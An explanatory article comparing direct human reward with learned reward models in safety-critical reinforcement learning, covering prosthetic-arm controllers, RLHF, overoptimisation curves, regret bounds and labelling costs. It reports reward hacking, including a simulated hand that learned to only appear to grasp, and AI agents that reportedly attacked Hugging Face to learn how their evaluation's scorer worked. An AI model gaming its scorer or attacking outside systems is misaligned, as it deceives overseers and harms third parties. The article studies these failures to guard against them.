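# Direct human reward in safety-critical reinforcement learning, and when to use it instead of a learned reward model

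## What it means for a person to supply the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. In the textbook case, a programmer writes the formula that produces the reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good formula, so researchers ask people to judge the behaviour instead, usually only a sample of it. They then fit a model to those judgements, called the reward model, which scores the rest. Direct human reward uses no reward model. A person watches what the system has just done and scores it, and the system learns directly from that score.

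Once trained, a reward model takes little effort to run, but it can misjudge any action it scores without human oversight. A person has to spend time on each score and can score only what they have seen. This tradeoff matters most in safety-critical tasks, where a single wrong action can cause serious or irreversible harm.

### A powered arm that learns to reach

*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) describes a prosthetic arm controller trained with a person's key presses as its only reward. Electrodes on the skin of an able-bodied volunteer picked up electrical activity in the muscles, and the controller had to turn those signals into movement of a simulated arm with one motor at the elbow and another at the wrist.

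The state is what the controller can observe at a given moment. Here it consists of four numbers: the two joint angles and two summaries of muscle activity, one comparing the biceps with the triceps and the other comparing the muscles that bend the wrist with those that straighten it. The action is a pair of joint velocities, which the controller sets every 5 milliseconds. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. This controller draws each joint's velocity at random from a bell curve, and learning shifts the curve's centre and changes its width. Without some randomness, the arm would keep repeating its first movements and never find better ones.

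The trainer sat at a screen that showed the target posture laid over the arm's actual posture. One key sent a reward of +0.5 and another sent −0.5. If the trainer pressed nothing, the reward was zero.

A learner of this kind does not simply chase the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of methods for learning from human feedback, define it in a way that comes to

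$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \cdots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward that follows the learner's next action, $r_2$ the reward that follows the action after it, and so on without end. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Pilarski and colleagues used 0.99, which sounds far-sighted until one remembers how short the steps are. A reward that arrives half a second later, or a hundred steps on, keeps about 37% of its weight, and one that arrives two seconds later keeps less than 2%.

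One more quantity matters for what follows. Write $V(s)$ for the return that the current policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return if the learner first takes action $a$ and then goes back to its policy. The difference,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

is the advantage: how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Suppose the muscles signal a reach and the arm, early in training, stays still four times out of five (worth 0) and extends slowly the fifth time (worth 1). Then $V$ is 0.2 and the slow extension has an advantage of 0.8. Later in training the arm nearly always extends quickly, which is worth 2. The same slow extension now has an advantage of about −1. The movement is no worse than it was, but the arm's habits have improved around it.

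### The usual pipeline, and where the model replaces people

Most current work with human judgements instead uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning that year's leading language models and divided it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy.

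*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. In the first step, people watch two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and say which they prefer. For the arm, the clips would show two attempts at a reach, side by side.

In the second step, a neural network learns to assign a reward $\hat r$ to each moment of behaviour, so that the clips people prefer come out with higher totals. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the totals for the two clips, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

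$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

An option whose total reward is one point higher than the other's has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead raises that to about 95%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so the rewards are inferred from people's choices without anyone assigning a number.

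The third step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\hat r$ as the reward. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x)\big],$$

the average modelled reward over the policy's own outputs $x$, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. No person appears in that expression. This is where the reward model stands in for people, and it does so for nearly everything: Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The steps can run at the same time or in repeated rounds. With language models, Casper and colleagues note, developers often run them one after another, so that whatever the policy does between two rounds of labelling gets its score from the model alone.

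Christiano and colleagues used a learned reward model because they considered using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

### What stands between the judgement and the policy

Researchers have tried several arrangements between those two extremes, but they do not label them consistently. The easiest way to distinguish the arrangements is by what happens to a person's judgement before it changes the policy.

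In the most literal arrangement, the person's score is the reward. Pilarski and colleagues used the trainer's key press directly as $r$ in the return, and no part of their system predicts which key the trainer would have pressed. In *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*, Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) did something similar with a simulated human arm moved by six muscles. Participants rated each two-second reach from −2 to +2 after it finished. The program added the rating to an automated reward that penalised muscular effort and distance from the target, so the person supplied only part of the reward.

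Even with direct human reward, both controllers learn a critic, a running estimate of $V$ that predicts the sum of future rewards. Each update relies partly on this prediction, which can be wrong. But the person still supplies the rewards, and every key press or rating corrects the critic.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats the person's score as an advantage. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's scores for the same action change with how well the learner has been behaving. A trainer may praise the slow extension while the arm is clumsy and mark it down once the arm is quick, which is how the advantage moved in the worked example. COACH therefore uses the score in the update where an estimated advantage would otherwise go, and it has no critic. In one sense, that makes it the most direct arrangement.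 The trainer's job is also harder, because they have to judge an action against the learner's current habits and can only guess at those habits by watching.

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), as in COACH, a person watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad, but TAMER uses these live scores to learn a reward model. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system that fits a model of the trainer's scores, updates it whenever a new score comes in, and takes whichever action the model predicts the trainer would score highest. The system does not add up future rewards, on the reasoning that an attentive trainer has already taken the consequences into account. TAMER therefore only partly bypasses the reward model. The trainer can correct the model within moments of seeing it go wrong, but the model still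 determines the agent's actions, including in states the trainer has never scored and after the trainer has left.

RLHF has the least direct link between the person and the reward. People compare clips or texts, a reward model converts many of these comparisons into a reward, and a separate learning process then trains the policy on that reward, often long after the people have finished comparing.

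The distinction that matters for safety is between COACH and TAMER, and common labels can obscure it. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) classifies both the prosthetic-arm work and TAMER as reward shaping, although the prosthetic-arm work uses the trainer's score directly and TAMER uses an estimate of it. Christiano and colleagues did distinguish them, noting that TAMER also learns a reward function, while the systems of Pilarski and MacGlashan learn only in episodes where the trainer gives feedback.

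Policies trained on direct human reward still extrapolate. If a trainer rewards an elbow movement at one joint angle, the arm becomes more likely to make that movement at nearby angles, where nobody has scored it. Direct human reward ensures only that every score in the training signal comes from a person. An unscored movement can still be bad, but no reward model has given it a high score.

### Scoring, showing and stopping

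People can also teach a machine by demonstration, which is easy to confuse with reward. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for example by guiding a robot arm through a reach, and the system learns to copy it. Poole and Lee distinguish the two methods by who performs the task, since a person giving feedback never has to. Knox and Stone thought this a strong point in favour of scoring. Some robots have more moving parts than simple controls can handle, and some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, need an expert at the controls, yet an onlooker may still be able to tell a good performance from a poor one. The two methods also work well together, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest starting a policy from demonstrations and refining it with scores.

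Intervention means blocking or replacing an action before it takes effect, whereas a reward always comes after the action. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A controller that acts every 5 milliseconds, as the prosthetic arm's does, takes 40 to 160 further actions in that time. A score of −0.5 may make the arm less likely to hit the table again, but the arm has already hit it once. Preventing the first accident therefore requires another method, either instead of direct human reward or alongside it.

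### Where the recommendation comes from

The advice to use direct human reward when safety is at stake rests on a brief, tentative suggestion. Casper and colleagues make it in one sentence of a long survey, under the heading "Using direct human oversight". They write that learning a reward model is efficient, but "it might be necessary to directly provide rewards" in certain safety-critical situations. They do not say which situations they mean, how an engineer would recognise one, or how many judgements the approach would take. They list it among possible remedies for the weaknesses of reward models, next to scoring outputs on several objectives at once and tracking the model's uncertainty.

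The one study cited in support is the COACH paper by MacGlashan and colleagues. In its robot experiment, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, such as following the ball and backing away when it came close. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, sent scores of +1, +4 or −1 from a Nintendo Wii controller. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including testing. This is decent evidence that a skilled trainer can quickly teach a real robot simple behaviours with scores alone. However, nothing in the experiment was dangerous, and the paper's aim was to let people without programming skills teach robots, not to study safety.

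The citation is also odd because MacGlashan and colleagues argue against reading human scores as reward in the strict sense. They warn that if a learner treats a trainer's scores as reward to maximise, the trainer has to make sure the scores contain no accidental loopholes. Their own method reads the scores as comments on the learner's behaviour. The study therefore supports training on a person's own scores, which is direct human reward in the broad sense, but it does not show that having the learner maximise those scores is safe.

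A safety motive appears earlier in the literature, in Knox and Stone's 2009 paper, which opens by saying that a self-driving car should not learn by hitting road barriers and endangering pedestrians. They proposed having a person help the agent learn in fewer trials, and the system they built for this contains a reward model. Concern about harmful mistakes is therefore a reason to involve people closely in training, but whether it is also a reason to do without the reward model depends on the task.

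### What the choice depends on

The first consideration is how bad a single error would be. The worse the possible outcome, the stronger the case for having a person look at the behaviour that training rewards, and the less a reward model's good average score should count. In a simulation, a reward model's mistake wastes some computing time, and the developers can find and correct it later. But if the policy controls a powered arm on a real person and has trained on one overrated movement, it may make that movement with full force near the person's face or a hot pan.

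Tasks also differ enormously in how many judgements the training needs. The trainer of the simulated prosthetic arm spent less than ten minutes on it. Jagodnik's participants rated about 500 reaches an hour, which is fast enough for a task that a controller can learn in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. Atari games take thousands of hours of play to learn well, and Christiano and colleagues judged it infeasible for an agent to learn them only while a trainer gives feedback. A task can therefore be dangerous enough to justify having a person score every action, but take far too long to learn for anyone to do so.

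Finally, people may be unable to judge the behaviour at all. This condition is the easiest to overlook, because removing the reward model does not fix it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight so that it appeared to grasp the object, and the viewers could not tell that it hadn't. That training used a reward model, but the model accurately reflected the viewers' judgements, so they would have rewarded the same behaviour if they had scored every attempt themselves.

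## Judging whether a learned reward model can be relied on

A reward model can be right nearly all the time and still lead to a bad policy, because training makes high-scoring actions more common whether or not they deserve their scores. If the model scores an action too highly, the policy tends to take that action more often.

### How training finds the errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a system that can answer a question in three ways. Before training, it gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an unrelated feature on which the third answer is strong. The model looks sound on the two common answers because it ranks the better one higher, but it gives the highest score to the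 third answer, which is both the rarest and the worst.

To follow this through training, suppose the third answer scores 1 on the irrelevant feature and the other two score 0. The model's scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. If training strikes the best balance between the model's score and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the new probability of an answer $z$ is

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda},$$

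where $\pi_0(z)$ is the answer's probability before training, $r(z)$ is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ lets training push harder.

| Penalty λ | Share of the bad answer | Average model score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training helps because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. With heavier training, the bad answer takes over and true quality falls, while the score the developers are watching keeps rising. Training against an imperfect score until this happens is called overoptimisation.

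An inaccurate score does not always have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores everything too high by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the top-scoring output does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training selects. True quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the errors lie.

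### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracing such curves with human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts, always marking the higher-scoring text as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small model and checked the gold score along the way.

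They optimised using best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. Both move the system away from its starting point, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. It is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 when n is 1,000.

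Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They doubt the reinforcement learning formula near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

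Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimization. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training and peaked at almost the same distance.

The paper also separates two kinds of error. Suppose a score is the true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$. Picking high scores then partly picks lucky noise, and on average the true gain is only

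$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of the apparent gain. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent improvement is illusory. But when quality and noise both follow bell curves, more selection never makes the true quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore blame most of the fall on outputs that leave the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, a reward model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

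Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of a person, and their study leaves out any gap between what human judges reward and what they want. That gap is why the robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may no longer hold once systems are capable enough to manipulate their scorer.

### Overoptimisation in current models

The same pattern appears with newer models and other kinds of score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A model trained on medical questions scored highest on a separate medical test, at 31.2%, near step 240. By step 600 its test score had slipped below that peak, although its training score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the separate test score dropped 22 points from its peak.

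In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model got worse early in training while its reward rose. Its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. On a set of 320 questions, training made 141 right answers wrong and corrected only 4 wrong ones. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Papers on this subject report training runs that went wrong, so we can't tell from either study how often this happens.

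Developers usually check whether a reward model is reliable by testing it, before use, on pairs or sets of outputs whose correct ranking they already know. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one good answer and three bad ones. The best model listed in the paper averaged 84.1%, compared with about 25% for guessing. It scored 96.7% on safety prompts, or about 15 wrong choices in 450. Malik and colleagues found test accuracy useful but not sufficient for predicting how well a reward model would train a policy. A high-scoring reward model could do markedly worse if it came from a different family of language models than the policy.

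Reward models with similar test accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train a copy of the same language model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the other collapsed.

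The difference seems to lie in the reasons behind the reward models' verdicts. In one example, someone says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from the model that ruined its policy rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other model. Two training runs cannot establish the cause, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which reasons were sound. Still, the result is a serious reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy alone.

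Part of the problem is that, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on outputs from other systems, whereas training applies it only to outputs of the current policy. The policy's outputs change during training, so a test run beforehand soon stops representing the outputs that the reward model scores.

### Small average errors and large losses

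In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model's small average error on its training data does not bound the loss of a policy trained on that model.

Scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Let $D(a)$ be the share of the training data in which action $a$ appears, $r(a)$ its true reward and $\hat r(a)$ the model's score. The average error is

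$$\varepsilon = \sum_a D(a)\,\big|\hat r(a) - r(a)\big|.$$

The loss, usually called regret, is the true reward of the best action minus the true reward of the action the policy takes. Suppose a harmful action $b$ has a true reward of 0 and makes up a share δ of the data. The model scores $b$ at 1, above every other action, and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is then exactly δ, but a policy that maximises the model's score will always take $b$ and lose the full true reward of the best action. Making $b$ rarer in the data shrinks the average error towards zero without reducing the loss.

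This argument holds if developers measure error as an average over the training data rather than over the trained policy's behaviour, if some harmful behaviour is so rare in those data that misjudging it completely barely changes the average, and if nothing stops training from making that behaviour common. Even then, the argument shows only that some model with a small average error would lead to a harmful policy. Many others with the same average error would do no harm, because their mistakes lie elsewhere or are too small to change which action scores highest.

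If every possible action makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the loss is at most $\varepsilon/p$. But if the rarest action makes up only one ten-thousandth of the data, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00001. The bound is useless where actions vary continuously, as in a prosthetic arm, or where the output is free text, because $p$ is zero when most of what the policy could do never appears in the data.

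### What 10,000 clean checks can establish

An engineer might test a reward model by checking a random sample of the behaviour it approves. Suppose she checks 10,000 cases carefully and finds none harmful. If the true rate of wrong approvals is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^{10{,}000}$, which drops to 5% when $q$ is about 0.0003. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of checks to estimate this limit is known as the rule of three. Drug regulators require this rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The paper warns that not observing a side effect does not show that the drug is free of it.

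Training or best-of-n sampling may then search through 10,000 independent candidates. At an error rate of 3 in 10,000, the chance of meeting at least one wrongly approved candidate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.95.$$

Even if a test of the reward model finds no wrongly approved candidates, a search can still be almost certain to find one. If that candidate also has the highest score, best-of-n will choose it and reinforcement learning will make it more common.

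The rate of 3 in 10,000 is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. If it were 1 in 100,000, the same search would encounter an error only about 10% of the time, but the test cannot distinguish between the two rates. To be 95% confident that a search of 10,000 candidates has no more than a 1% chance of encountering an error, the engineer would need about 3 million clean checks.

Real training also differs from a random search. Once the policy happens to find an error that increases its reward, it produces similar behaviour more often, so it encounters that error far more often than the calculation predicts. The bound covers only behaviour like the behaviour she sampled, and it no longer applies once training changes what the policy does.

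### Comparing the model with the people it replaces

Direct human reward still contains human errors, which people make even when they can see everything they need. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a language model's summaries. In another, people overlooked security flaws that an AI coding assistant had introduced. Such errors also weaken the rare-event test. If the engineer misses half of the harmful cases she looks at, her 10,000 clean checks support an upper limit of only about 6 harmful cases in 10,000.

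Reward models handle random mistakes better than single scores do. Suppose a trainer presses the wrong key one time in ten. Under direct human reward, each wrong press goes straight into an update, and later correct presses have to undo it. A reward model fits many scores at once, so correct scores for similar behaviour can outweigh the wrong ones. If three people with that error rate score the same action independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

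In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer some large-scale evidence of this averaging. They repeated the gold-model design with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, then added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The best quality they could reach still rose with the number of comparisons along a curve of the same shape, though the curve fitted slightly less closely. They used only simulated judges and did not train a policy. Averaging does not remove errors that raters share, and human mistakes are less independent than simulated noise. Casper and colleagues note that different raters can make the same error.

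Engineers can also inspect a reward model before it affects anything. They can freeze it, run it on thousands of difficult cases, correct it and run the same cases again. They cannot do this with a human trainer, who gets tired and changes their standards over an afternoon. A model that outputs a single number also returns the same score for the same input, which makes faults easier to reproduce. Generative reward models may not, since their reasoning can vary between runs. But a consistent model also repeats an error every time the policy exploits it, whereas a person who notices the trick can stop rewarding it.

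Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a computer and reported in *RLAnything* that a reward model trained alongside the policy gave more useful signals than outcomes that relied on human labels. However, their reward model judged every step, while the outcome signal was a single verdict on the whole task. The advantage may therefore come from judging more often, so the result does not show that a model beats a person who scores each step.

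Bypassing the reward model is most justified when people can easily recognise the harm but the training data rarely contain it. For example, anyone watching can see a powered arm swinging towards someone's face, though few of the recorded clips may show it. But an onlooker cannot see the arm's motor slowly overheating, so removing the reward model would gain nothing in that case, and a temperature sensor would detect the problem better than either a person or the model.

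### Repairing the reward model

Before giving up on a reward model, developers can try to make it harder to exploit. One approach is to train several models on the same judgements, from different random starting points, and to treat disagreement between them as a sign that they are guessing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes such ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. The policy can then train on a cautious score, such as

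$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \text{average score} - k \times \text{spread of the scores},$$

where $k$ sets the degree of caution. In the three-answer example, suppose the models agree on the two common answers, but their scores for the bad one average 0.64 with a spread of 0.2. With $k = 1$ its cautious score is 0.44, safely below the best answer's 0.54. If every model has learned the same irrelevant feature, however, they will agree on the bad answer too, and the penalty will do nothing.

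This method has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinarily fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. That condition is often in doubt in safety-critical tasks. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues which found, according to its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

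Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score available at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues worked out how far it is worth going. Under their assumptions, the average gain in quality is at most

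$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. They recommend setting $K$ close to $\log(pM)$, since a policy that goes further risks overoptimising. Labels therefore buy distance slowly: doubling their number justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

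For rare harm, a KL limit gives much less protection than it seems to, because it restricts an average. If the starting policy chooses an action 3 times in 10,000, raising that to 1 time in 100 requires a KL divergence of only about 0.025, and raising it to 1 in 10 requires about 0.49. A policy can stay very close to its starting point by this measure and still take a dangerous action more than 300 times as often. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01.

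Collecting fresh labels deals with the cause more directly. After some training, people judge the policy's current behaviour, and the developers retrain the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a fixed distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Going from one round to two improves quality as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing gains when they retrained on updated human feedback to slow overoptimisation. With very frequent rounds, this method starts to resemble TAMER, in which the trainer's latest scores continually update the model.

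Lai and colleagues trained a reward model by rewarding it only when both its verdict and its reasons were right, as judged by another model. On one benchmark, 46.9% of a model's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons after training on verdicts alone. Training on both verdicts and reasons reduced this share substantially, but it was still 29.2%. They also report that this training led to better policies.

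### Training without a separate reward model

Direct human reward is not the only way to do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy straight from recorded comparisons. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy given earlier and solves it for the reward:

$$r(z) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 then depends only on how much more likely the policy has made each answer. DPO adjusts the policy until those predictions fit people's recorded choices, and the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

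DPO has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods follow the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which reviews that work, notes that quality can start to fall before training has gone through the data once. DPO suits a developer who already has a good set of comparisons, wants a simpler process than RLHF, and can tolerate some bad outputs. It is a poor substitute for direct human reward in a dangerous task, because people usually make the comparisons beforehand and do not score what the policy is currently doing.

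A programmatic check replaces the human judge with a rule that a computer can apply. It can run the tests for a piece of code, compare an answer with the known solution, or confirm that a reply obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" (an example from *RewardBench 2*). When a rule captures the whole requirement, a program is a better scorer than a reward model or a person, because it costs little to run and applies the rule consistently. For the prosthetic arm, a program could check a limit on speed or contact force every 5 milliseconds, far faster than any trainer could react. It is harder to write a rule for whether the arm's movement looks natural to its user.

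Many tasks call for both a check on the final outcome and a reward model that scores each step. Wang and colleagues combined the two and retrained the reward model as the policy changed. In a text game about household tasks, success on familiar kinds of task rose from 39.0% before training to 51.1% with a fixed reward model and 55.6% with a retrained one. For agents operating a computer, retraining added only 1.3 points. A program can verify the outcomes of these tasks, which keeps the reward model tied to actual results.

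A program can still have loopholes, and capable systems may look for them. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. The agents were being tested, not trained, but developers who rely on an automatic scorer during training should also protect it from the system it scores.

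### Signs that a reward model should not be the only scorer

A high score from the reward model is not enough to show that training has worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends also testing the final system with new human judgements, prompts designed to make it fail, safety tests, and checks on whether its confidence matches its accuracy. In a safety-critical task, developers should start such tests during training. Any of the following is a reason to add a human or programmatic scorer, or to stop:

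- The reward model's score keeps rising while people's ratings of the policy's latest behaviour level off or fall.
- Reviewers who look only at the highest-scoring behaviour find cases they would reject.
- Length, formatting, jargon or another surface feature grows, but accuracy does not.
- The policy now does things that rarely or never appear in the data used to train and test the reward model.
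- Several reward models trained on the same judgements disagree more and more about the policy's behaviour.
- The reward model reaches correct verdicts for reasons that an expert would not accept.
- Harmless changes, such as rewording an answer, change its score substantially.
- Training will search through more candidates than the number of clean checks can support, and a single wrong approval could cause serious harm.
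- The policy tries to find out how the scorer works, or to interfere with it.

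## Estimating how much human judgement the training needs

Putting people in place of a reward model takes hours of their time, and an engineer can estimate how many before training starts. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a single reach. The hours of judging come to

$$H = \frac{E \times f \times j \times m \times k}{60},$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes, $f$ the share of them that people judge, $j$ the number of judgements in each judged episode, $m$ the minutes each judgement takes and $k$ the number of people who score the same thing.

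Jagodnik's participants judged 500 reaches an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds, so $m$ is 0.12. At that rate, one person judging a million episodes once each would need 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Three raters per episode would bring the total to 6,000 person-hours. With one rater per episode, the total falls to 20 hours if only 1% of the episodes are judged or if the task needs only 10,000 episodes. Because the inputs multiply, errors of a factor of three in the same direction on two of them make the total wrong by a factor of nine.

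When a trainer scores continuously, as with the prosthetic arm, $j \times m$ is the length of the episode, because nobody can score live behaviour faster than it happens. A million two-second reaches take 556 hours to watch without breaks. Running ten copies of the learner at once would finish the training sooner, but ten people would have to watch, so the total hours of human time would stay the same.

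The hardest input to estimate is $E$, since nobody knows how many attempts a task needs until an agent has learned it. It helps to train in simulation first, with a program giving feedback in place of the human trainer. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments this way. On their simulated robots, comparisons made by people were usually between half as useful and just as useful as the program's, so an engineer using this method should allow for up to twice as many human judgements as the program needed.

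### The price that ruled it out in 2017

Christiano and colleagues rejected direct human reward because $E$ was too large. Each of their Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. With direct human reward, a person would have had to watch all 926 hours to train one agent on one game.

Their raters instead answered 5,500 comparisons per game, at three to five seconds each. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. The researchers estimated that the labour took roughly 5 hours and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25. At the same wage, 926 hours of watching would have cost about $6,700.

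Simpler tasks needed much less human judgement. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues compared the cost of labour with the cost of computing, which are almost the only considerations for an Atari game. They argued that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since labour and computing already cost about the same. A $6,700 bill is easier to justify when it might prevent an injury. Their calculation therefore shows that direct human reward was not worth the cost for learning games from scratch, but leaves open whether it is worth the cost for a dangerous task that takes fewer attempts.

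### Fewer attempts, dearer judgements

The Atari agents began by pressing buttons at random. A policy that has already learned from demonstrations or from large amounts of text starts much closer to the goal, which can greatly reduce $E$. If a beginner succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a trainer has to watch about 1,000 attempts on average before there is a success to reward, but only about five if pretraining has raised the success rate to one in five.

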